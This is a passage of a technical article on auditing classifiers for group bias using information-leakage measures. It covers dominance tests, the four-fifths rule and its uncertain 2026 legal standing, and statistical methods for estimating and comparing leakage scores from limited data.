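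The order does not depend on group shares. Rauh and colleagues note that it can be tested by varying the gain function under one fixed prior in which every group has some members, because changing the prior has the same effect as changing the gains. But the two classifiers must be compared under the same prior. Defect B, with approval rates of 90% and 30%, dominates the 50/40 classifier, yet it had the lower min-entropy leakage when its applicants were 90% majority and the other classifier's were evenly split. That reversal cannot happen when both classifiers have the same group shares.

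Dominance also allows ties. If group A makes up 90% of applicants, min-entropy leakage is zero for both 60/30 and 50/40.

### A test for two groups

With two groups, an auditor can check for dominance on a graph with group B's acceptance rate on the horizontal axis and group A's on the vertical axis. For the 60/30 employer, the auditor marks the point 30% across and 60% up, then joins it with straight lines to the bottom-left corner (nobody accepted) and the top-right corner (everybody accepted). Points on the first line show the rates if the employer keeps only a fraction of its acceptances, and points on the second show the rates if it also accepts a fraction of the people it rejected. The two lines together form the classifier's curve, and one classifier dominates another exactly when its curve is never below the other's.

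At 40% on the horizontal axis, the 60/30 curve is at 65.7%, well above the 50/40 employer's point at 50%. The 60/30 curve is higher everywhere except at the two corners, where all such curves meet. If the two classifiers favour different groups, the auditor should first swap the labels "accepted" and "rejected" for one of them, which doesn't change the leakage.

*Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* (Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi, 2025) connects this kind of plot to hypothesis testing. Someone trying to tell groups A and B apart can mistake a member of B for a member of A, or the reverse. Statisticians plot the lowest achievable rate of one error against the rate of the other, which gives the curve described here turned upside down. Fernandes and colleagues show how these curves correspond to the refinement order on channels with two rows.

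For yes-or-no decisions, the auditor doesn't even need to draw the curves, because their slopes are ratios of acceptance and rejection rates. If two classifiers both favour group A, the first dominates the second exactly when both of these ratios are at least as large for the first:

- group A's acceptance rate divided by group B's
- group B's rejection rate divided by group A's

For 60/30 the ratios are 2 and 1.75, and for 50/40 they are 1.25 and 1.2.

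The plot also works for decisions with several outcomes. The auditor sorts the outcomes by how much more common they are in group A than in group B, starting with the highest ratio, and adds up each group's percentages in that order. For example, the lender that gives group A better interest rates approves 60% of each group. It gives low-rate approvals to 50% of A and 20% of B, rejects 40% of each, and gives high-rate approvals to 10% of A and 40% of B. Its curve passes through 20% across and 50% up, then 60% across and 90% up.

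Between the corners, this curve touches the 60/30 curve at one point and is above it everywhere else. The lender therefore dominates the 60/30 employer, even though the lender's parity gap in approvals is zero. Someone could reproduce the 60/30 rates by accepting everyone who got the low interest rate and a quarter of those the lender rejected. With groups of equal size, min-entropy leakage is 0.379 bits in both cases, while mutual information is 0.117 bits for the lender and 0.067 bits for the employer.

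No such simple plot exists for three or more groups. An auditor can instead use standard linear programming software to search for a table R that satisfies the equation above.

### A pair that cannot be ordered

Another employer accepts 10% of group A and nobody from group B (10/0), which is the same ten-point gap as at the 50/40 employer. The ratio of group A's acceptance rate to group B's is 1.25 at the 50/40 employer and infinite at the 10/0 employer, so the 10/0 employer is worse by this measure. But the ratio of group B's rejection rate to group A's is 1.2 at the 50/40 employer and only 1.11 at the 10/0 employer, so the 50/40 employer is worse by that one. The two curves cross at about (29%, 36%), so neither classifier dominates the other.

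By the theorem, there must then be observers who disagree about which employer leaks more. A small change in group shares is enough to produce the disagreement:

| | 50/40 employer | 10/0 employer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing ratio if A is 46% of applicants | 1.026 | 1.085 |
| Guessing ratio if A is 54% of applicants | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| Mutual information if A is 46% | 0.007 bits | 0.053 bits |
| Mutual information if A is 54% | 0.007 bits | 0.050 bits |

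Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the guessing ratio. When group A is the minority, the observer starts by guessing "B". An acceptance from the 10/0 employer corrects this guess, which happens for 4.6% of all applicants. When group A is the majority, the observer already guesses "A", so an acceptance only confirms the guess. A rejected applicant still has a 51.4% chance of belonging to A, so the guess never changes. At the 50/40 employer that chance is 49.5%, so the observer guesses "B" after a rejection.

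Both ratios are 1.1 when the groups are equally large, and the order of the employers reverses at that point. If group A makes up more than about 54.5% of applicants, both ratios are exactly 1, so the measure doesn't distinguish the employers.

Mutual information gives the 10/0 employer the higher score in both rows, and would do so for any group shares, because that employer's score is always at least 0.10 bits times the smaller group's share, while the 50/40 employer's score is at most 0.03 bits times that share. Information theorists call a channel "more capable" than another if its mutual information is at least as high for every prior. According to *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023), a more capable channel does not guarantee better decisions, but a dominant one does.

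The two employers illustrate the warning. Suppose the groups are equally large and an observer acts against anyone with more than a 46% chance of being in group A. The 10/0 employer's decisions don't help this observer, because even a rejected applicant has a 47.4% chance of being in group A. The 50/40 employer's decisions do help, because a rejected applicant's chance is only 45.5%.

If there are two groups and one classifier has at least as much min-entropy leakage as another for every possible group share, it dominates the other. Changing the group shares changes how much evidence the observer needs before switching guesses, so trying every share covers every threshold at which an observer might act. With two groups, only these thresholds matter. Mutual information is less useful for this test because it adds up the gains at all thresholds, so a large gain at some can hide a loss at others.

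### Repairs that lower the score but help some observers

The same problem can affect repairs. Rauh and colleagues give an example with abstract variables that translates directly into a classifier with three groups. Groups 1 and 2 each make up 37.5% of applicants, and group 3 makes up 25%. A developer repairs the difference between groups 1 and 2 by giving both their average approval rate:

| | Before the repair | After the repair |
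|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, group 1 | 0% | 33.3% |
| Approval rate, group 2 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Approval rate, group 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Mutual information | 0.66 bits | 0.31 bits |
| Gain of an observer who tells group 2 from group 3 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Rauh and colleagues prove that mutual information can never rise when a channel merges groups in this way. In this example it falls, as do the overall parity gap and min-entropy leakage. But the gap between groups 2 and 3 doubles from 33 to 67 points, which helps an observer who scores 1 for correctly identifying a member of either group and 0 for anyone in group 1. The original channel does not dominate the repaired one, so an auditor who checked for dominance would notice that the repair had made something worse.

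A classifier and its mirror image sometimes can't be ordered either. In another example from Rauh and colleagues, one channel corresponds to approving 90% of group A and nobody from B, and the other to approving 90% of B and nobody from A. With equal groups, an observer who earns 2 for identifying a member of A and 1 for a member of B earns 1.4 on average from the first classifier and 1.45 from the second. Most people would call the two classifiers equally biased, but they aren't equivalent under the refinement order because it includes observers who care more about one group than the other.

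### Differences, ratios and the four-fifths rule

People who measure disparate impact disagree about whether to compare acceptance rates by subtraction or by division. The 50/40 and 10/0 employers have the same difference but ratios of 0.8 and 0. The four-fifths rule uses the ratio, so the 50/40 employer is exactly at the limit, while the 10/0 employer fails as badly as possible.

Both views are reasonable. The difference measures how many people lose out, which is 50 in every 500 applicants from group B at either employer. The ratio adjusts for how scarce the jobs are. An employer that hires only 5% of group A can never have a gap above five points in that group's favour, even if it hires no one from group B.

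If two classifiers favour the same group and one dominates the other, the dominating one's bias is at least as severe by both the difference and the ratio. The difference and the ratio can therefore rank two such classifiers in opposite orders only when neither dominates. Choosing between the two measures then means deciding which kind of harm matters more, and no theorem about leakage can settle that.

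The ratio also depends on which decision people want. A classifier that approves 99% of group A and 90% of group B has a ratio of 0.91 and passes the four-fifths rule, although it rejects members of B ten times as often as members of A. Swapping its labels gives approval rates of 1% and 10% and lowers the ratio to 0.1, but doesn't change the score on any leakage measure.

The rule's legal standing is now uncertain. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, concluded that the guidelines "embrace an unconstitutional reading" of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. In its announcement, the Justice Department argues that the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race, because employers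 could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. Former leaders of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, disagree. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, they reply that the Supreme Court has long found the law's provisions on disparate treatment and disparate impact compatible.

The EEOC has proposed rescinding the guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the agency projected in its agenda that final action would come in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027. No final rule had been reported by early December. The federal personnel office, OPM, has already removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. However, DirectEmployers (2026) notes that in June the government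 renewed approval for record-keeping under the guidelines until June 2029.

*Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (Daily Report, 2026) points out that withdrawing the guidelines would not end liability for disparate impact, because that liability is part of Title VII itself. Experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep analyzing adverse impact. The four-fifths ratio is still a useful screening statistic, but an auditor shouldn't present 0.8 as a settled legal boundary.

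### How to report a ranking

An auditor who has to rank several classifiers can start with the comparisons that need no assumptions about the observer:

1. Calculate each classifier's channel, using the same division into groups for all of them.
2. Test every pair for dominance, with the two ratios for yes-or-no decisions and two groups, the plot for two groups and several outcomes, or linear programming for more groups.
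3. Where one classifier dominates another, report it as at least as severe, without naming a prior or a gain function.
4. Where neither dominates, either leave the pair unordered or state the prior and gain function that produce the reported order.

These tests produce two chains when applied to five classifiers with acceptance rates of 90/30, 60/30, 50/40, 10/0 and 5/0. The 90/30 classifier dominates 60/30, which dominates 50/40, and 10/0 dominates 5/0. No classifier in one chain dominates any in the other. A developer can therefore know that the worst defect is either 90/30 or 10/0, but needs further assumptions to choose between them.

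With groups of equal size, the 90/30 classifier ranks as more severe than the 10/0 classifier on both one-guess success (0.80 against 0.55) and mutual information (0.296 bits against 0.052). But 10/0 is more severe against an observer who acts only when more than 75% sure that someone belongs to group A, because 90/30 decisions never make the observer that sure. If that observer is the main concern, perhaps because company policy requires strong evidence before anyone acts on a suspicion, the developer should fix the 10/0 classifier first and give that reason in the report.

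## Estimating leakage from data and from the model

In the rankings so far, we treated each group's acceptance rate as known. But an auditor usually has to estimate these rates from a limited number of decisions, and errors in the rates carry over into the scores. The resulting estimates of both measures tend to be too high, especially when some groups are small.

### One person or a whole population

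An auditor can avoid this problem when scoring a single person by running a deterministic network on every combination of protected attribute values, as DICE does. This reveals every row of that person's channel, so the score has no sampling error. An average over many people is still an estimate, because those people are a sample.

Sampling error returns, even for one person, if the model's answers are partly random, as language models' answers often are. Suppose an auditor asks a language model the same yes-or-no question ten times for each of 16 protected combinations, and the chance of a "yes" is always 50%. The true leakage is zero, but some combinations will get seven or eight yeses and others only two or three. If the auditor calculates leakage from these frequencies, treating all combinations as equally likely, min-entropy leakage will average about 0.6 bits and mutual information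 about 0.07 bits.

To score a classifier for a whole population, the auditor needs data on many people.

### Why direct estimates are too high

The simplest method is to count how often each group receives each decision and put the observed frequencies into the formulas. Two groups with the same true acceptance rate will almost never have the same observed rate, and the difference can appear as leakage under both measures. Neither measure can fall below zero, so no negative errors offset these positive ones.

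One-guess success is computed from the largest entry in each column of the joint distribution. When the entries are estimated from noisy data, the largest estimate tends to exceed the true maximum, because chance affects which entry is largest. Chothia and Kawamoto (2014), in *Statistical Estimation of Min-Entropy Leakage*, report that their estimates were slightly above the true leakage in some experiments, and they had no correction for this. The error mostly disappears when one group is clearly the best guess after each decision, because chance then rarely changes which entry is largest.

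For mutual information, Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives the approximate size of the error. An entropy estimated from N observations of a variable with r possible values is too low by about (r − 1)/(2N) nats. Mutual information equals H(G) + H(D) − H(G,D), where the last term is the entropy of group and decision together. That term has the most possible values and therefore the largest underestimate, and subtracting it makes the result too high. Combining the three errors and converting to bits gives

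bias ≈ (|G| − 1)(|D| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits,

where |G| and |D| are the numbers of groups and decisions.

For the 50/40 hiring classifier, the estimate's upward bias is 0.0007 bits with 1,000 applicants, about a tenth of the true value. With 100 applicants, the bias is as large as the true value. DICE's test on the Adult Census data has 90 combinations of protected attributes. With that many combinations, 1,000 people and yes-or-no decisions, the bias is about 0.064 bits, roughly nine times the true score for a ten-point gap between two equally sized groups. A perfectly fair classifier would score about 0.064 bits on average.

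More data reduces the error in estimated mutual information faster than the error in estimated min-entropy leakage. If a classifier accepts each applicant in two groups of 500 with a probability of 45%, the true leakage is zero, but the estimate averages about 0.036 bits. Quadrupling the number of applicants halves this error and cuts the error in mutual information to a quarter.

### Correcting mutual information

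An auditor can subtract the approximate bias from the estimate. Bâ tested this on simulated motor insurance data with three age classes and four levels of claim severity. With 100 policyholders, the uncorrected estimate exceeded the true value of 0.0097 nats by about three times that value, while the corrected estimate was right on average. Bâ recommends the correction for samples of up to 200 and considers either estimate acceptable for samples of 500 or more. This advice suits a small table, but with 90 protected combinations, the bias is still too large to ignore in a sample of 1,000 people.

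The correction is particularly important when an auditor compares tables of different sizes. A classifier tends to look more biased when it is scored on combinations of race, sex and age than on sex alone, partly because the larger table inflates the estimate more. *Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the same kind of correction for ranking pairs of variables by how strongly they depend on each other.

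Subtraction fails when most cells of the table are nearly empty. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which estimates information in neural networks, some corrected values were impossible, as low as −3.2 bits. The problem was not visible in the uncorrected estimates, whose spread over five repeated runs was 0.148 bits where data were plentiful and only 0.025 bits where they were scarce. When almost every output occurs only once, each one appears to identify its label completely, so every run gives nearly the same wrong estimate.

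La Torre, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *To BEE or Not to BEE*, compared 18 estimators on randomly generated distributions. Chao-Shen and Chao-Wang-Jost needed the fewest samples to give stable estimates of mutual information. With 256 cells and 1,024 samples, the mean squared error was 0.0105 for direct counting (a typical error of about 0.15 bits) and 0.0011 for Chao-Wang-Jost (about 0.05 bits). Even the smaller error is several times the hiring classifier's score, so a better estimator still needs plenty of data when there are many groups and the disparities are small.

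The choice of estimator can also greatly change a result. La Torre and colleagues ran a short triangle-classification program 500 times, treating one side as secret. On the same data, the estimated conditional mutual information was 0.004 nats with direct counting and 0.127 nats with the Chao-Shen estimator. An auditor comparing classifiers should therefore use the same estimator for all of them.

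### Small groups

Capacity is the measure most sensitive to small groups, because one tiny group can set the highest rate for a decision. Suppose an employer accepts 45% of applicants regardless of group, and only five of its 1,000 applicants belong to a minority. By chance, all five might be rejected or four might be accepted, and on average their observed acceptance rate differs from 45% by about 18 points. The estimated capacity averages about 0.23 bits, which is more than the true capacity of the hiring classifier with a real ten-point gap.

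Under the real group shares, the same five people barely affect leakage. Estimated min-entropy leakage is zero, and the bias in the mutual information estimate is only 0.0007 bits. But both scores would be almost as low if the employer rejected the whole minority, so their stability is no reason to prefer them. The data contain little evidence about how the employer treats the minority, and an auditor should report that.

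Adding a group never lowers capacity, as *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* (2025) proves for the equivalent privacy measure. Each additional small group can raise capacity if its observed rate is extreme by chance. If the 1,000 applicants fall into 90 combinations of about 11 people each, a fair employer's highest and lowest observed rates will differ by about 70 percentage points, which gives a capacity of almost 0.8 bits.

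According to *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, the risk of overestimating also determines how many samples an estimate of maximal leakage needs. An analyst who only wants to avoid underestimating the leakage needs fewer samples. Avoiding underestimates is often enough in security, where a cautious overestimate does little harm, but a fairness auditor who overestimates leakage may send developers to repair the wrong classifier.

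### Combinations of protected attributes

Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, so even a large dataset may contain nobody from some of them. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau (2022) describe two common ways to handle this. The first is to weight each group's unfairness by its size, which makes estimation easier but allows severe discrimination against tiny groups. The second is to add a small artificial count to every cell. A group with no members in the data then gets an estimated acceptance rate of 50%, whatever its true rate, and the auditor's choice of artificial count can almost determine the final score.

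Molina and Loiseau instead try to infer how a classifier treats combinations of attributes from how it treats each attribute separately. They compare two groups by the ratio of their probabilities of receiving a given decision. If the attributes are independent of each other, both in the whole population and among people who receive the same decision, the ratios multiply. An employer who accepts men at 1.25 times the rate of women, and white people at 1.25 times the rate of black people, would then accept white men at 1.25 × 1.25 = 1.56 times the rate of black women.

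Those conditions rarely hold exactly. They fail completely for the employer who accepts only white women and black men, because sex determines race among the people accepted. Molina and Loiseau prove a limit for such cases that includes a penalty, which grows with the dependence between attributes. The limit covers most comparisons between randomly chosen people with the same decision, but not necessarily all. If it has to cover 90% of them, the penalty is about nine times the measure of dependence, so even moderate dependence makes the limit loose.

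Molina and Loiseau tested the method on American census data with eight protected attributes, using samples of 100 to 2,000 people. The approximation that multiplies ratios was reasonably close to the true unfairness, and closer when an algorithm treated some attributes jointly where there were enough data. They describe their guaranteed limits as "not very effective". An auditor could use the approximation to choose which combinations of attributes to investigate, then collect more data on those groups.

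### Counting cases in program code

For ordinary program code, an auditor can avoid sampling the program's decisions by using model counting, which converts the program into a logical formula and counts the combinations of inputs and outputs that satisfy it. Teuber and Beckert used counterSharp, which does this for C programs, to find the 12 pairs of score and decision that can occur in the two-threshold loan program. The result is exact for the assumed distribution of inputs. If the auditor estimates from data how common each credit score is, those estimates introduce sampling error.

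*Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (Biondi, Kawamoto and colleagues, 2018) describes several counting tools that can analyze programs with thousands of lines of C or Java. For a deterministic program, these tools count the possible outputs to find the capacity, which Biondi and colleagues call only a coarse upper bound on mutual information.

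Their own tool, HyLeak, combines exact analysis with random runs. It splits a program into parts, only one of which executes in any given run. It analyzes a part exactly if the part is deterministic or has a large table of inputs and outputs, and otherwise runs it repeatedly. The biases and variances of the parts add up, so HyLeak can correct the combined estimate and calculate a confidence interval. Random runs alone can miss rare events that affect the result. In a fairness audit, they might miss a rule that rejects a few older applicants.

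### Estimators that use neural networks

Counting doesn't work well for the internal representations of neural networks, which can take a huge range of values. A representation can also preserve almost every detail of its input. In theory it then contains as much information about a protected attribute as the input does, whatever the network has learned.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, designed a network whose leakage is easier to measure. Each neuron in one of its layers outputs either 0 or 1 at random, with a probability that the network calculates. Because that probability is known, a simple formula gives the mutual information between the neuron and the protected attribute. The calculation is exact for the people in the dataset, but they may be a poor sample of the population.

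During training, the method penalizes the sum of the neurons' mutual information, which is not always an upper bound on what the whole layer reveals, although Cerrato and colleagues present it as one. Suppose two neurons each output 1 half of the time in both groups, but their outputs always match for group A and always differ for group B. Each neuron alone has zero mutual information with the group, but together they reveal it completely. The proof relies on a difference between two measures of dependence never being negative, and here it is −1 bit. In their experiments, classifiers trained to recover the attribute from the layer did little better than chance on new data. This is some evidence that the method works in practice, but not a guarantee.

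Other researchers train a separate network to estimate mutual information. *Neural Estimation of Information Leakage for Secure Communication System Design* (2025) compares two popular versions. MINE can in principle reach the exact value, but its estimates vary a lot. InfoNCE is more stable but underestimates large values. This matters less for a protected attribute with two groups, because mutual information can't exceed one bit. The paper also proposes an estimator for discrete data. For a small table of groups and yes-or-no decisions, counting is simpler than any of these methods, and its error is easier to calculate.

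### Predicting the group

An auditor can also train a predictor to guess people's groups from the classifier's output. Vulnerability after the decision is the accuracy of the best possible guess, so any predictor's true accuracy is a lower bound on it. The auditor has to measure accuracy on people whose data wasn't used in training, since a predictor can memorize its training examples.

Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019) built a tool, *F-BLEAU*, on this principle. Besides counting, it uses nearest-neighbour rules, which guess that an output comes from the same secret as the most similar outputs in the training data. Given enough data, these rules approach the best possible accuracy. They can need far fewer examples than counting, which gives no information about outputs absent from the training data.

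In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 possible outputs, counting needed 35,016 examples to come within 5% of the lowest possible error rate, and the simplest nearest-neighbour rule needed 333. In a noisier system of the same size, both needed about 153,000. Cherubin and colleagues also designed a system in which similar outputs came from different secrets, and there counting needed fewer examples than the nearest-neighbour rule. No method is best for every system, so F-BLEAU runs several and selects the one that converges fastest.

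F-BLEAU was also tested on 100,000 location records from San Francisco with random noise added. At the highest noise level, the true min-entropy leakage was 1.988 bits. leakiEst, an older tool based on counting, gave 2.585 bits, while F-BLEAU gave 1.862. The errors are in the expected directions, because leakiEst counts chance patterns as leakage and a trained predictor misses some real patterns.

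With little test data, even the lower bound is uncertain. A predictor with a true accuracy of 55%, the one-guess success rate for a ten-point gap, could easily score between 49% and 61% on 250 people, so a score of 55% would not rule out pure guessing. The auditor should use the lower end of the confidence interval as the bound, and should not try many predictors on the same test data and report only the best.

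F-BLEAU's results on electronic passports illustrate the problem. Cherubin and colleagues analyzed the passports' response times, using about 1,000 examples for each country and holding out a quarter for testing. For two countries, leakiEst found no significant leakage, but F-BLEAU's predictors were right 51% and 54% of the time. Cherubin and colleagues conclude that a successful attack exists in both cases. Averaging over 100 random splits of the data, as they did, cannot make up for the small dataset. Even 1,000 independent tests would leave a margin of error of about three points either way, so 51% is no evidence of an attack and 54% is modest evidence. They acknowledge that F-BLEAU does not provide confidence intervals.

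*Accounting for Missing Events in Statistical Information Leakage Analysis* (2025) addresses a related limitation, noting that current statistical methods need samples that cover most possible combinations of secret and output.

### Deciding whether two scores really differ

Before comparing two scores, an auditor should check whether each one is distinguishable from zero. The standard test for mutual information relies on the fact that, if decision and group are independent, 2N ln 2 times the estimate in bits approximately follows a chi-square distribution with (|G| − 1)(|D| − 1) degrees of freedom. With two groups, yes-or-no decisions and 1,000 people, a fair classifier has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.0028 bits. With 90 groups, that threshold rises to about 0.081 bits. Bâ points out that the test already allows for the estimator's bias, so an auditor who subtracts this bias from the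 estimate must lower the threshold by the same amount.

For min-entropy leakage, Chothia and Kawamoto search for the highest and lowest vulnerabilities statistically compatible with the observed table. If the auditor knows that the two groups are equally large, a sample of 1,000 applicants to the 50/40 employer gives an interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.25 bits. The method requires expected counts of five or more in at least 80% of the cells, so Chothia and Kawamoto warn that it usually needs many more observations than estimating mutual information does.

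When the scores come from separate samples, the auditor can divide their difference by its standard error, which is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. A result above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. For mutual information, Biondi and colleagues' variance formula reduces, in the case of simple random sampling, to

standard error ≈ √( variance of log2( P(g,d) / (P(g)P(d)) ) / N ).

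The table compares the 50/40 employer with the selective 5/0 employer. It assumes 1,000 applicants at each, split equally between the groups, and gives standard errors in brackets:

| | 50/40 employer | 5/0 employer | Difference | Difference divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy leakage | 0.138 (0.041) | 0.070 (0.013) | 0.067 (0.043) | 1.6 |
| Mutual information | 0.0073 (0.0046) | 0.0255 (0.0051) | 0.018 (0.007) | 2.7 |

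Mutual information and min-entropy leakage rank the employers in opposite orders, but only the ranking by mutual information is statistically clear. We would need about 1,600 applicants at each employer for the ranking by min-entropy leakage to meet the same standard. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap would be the wrong test, because the 95% intervals for mutual information overlap slightly even though the difference is 2.7 times its standard error.

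The standard errors are unreliable for scores close to zero because the errors there are lopsided. They also don't apply when two classifiers have judged the same applicants, because chance features of the sample affect both scores. The auditor can then draw many new samples from the applicants, with replacement, and calculate the difference between the two classifiers' scores in each sample. If nearly all of these differences have the same sign, the ranking of the classifiers is probably real. With many small groups, resampling adds more upward bias, so the auditor should first merge groups or collect more data.

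When a developer ranks many classifiers by estimated severity, the one at the top is likely to be there partly by luck. Measuring the top few again on new applicants gives a fairer estimate of how severe each defect is before the developer chooses which to fix.
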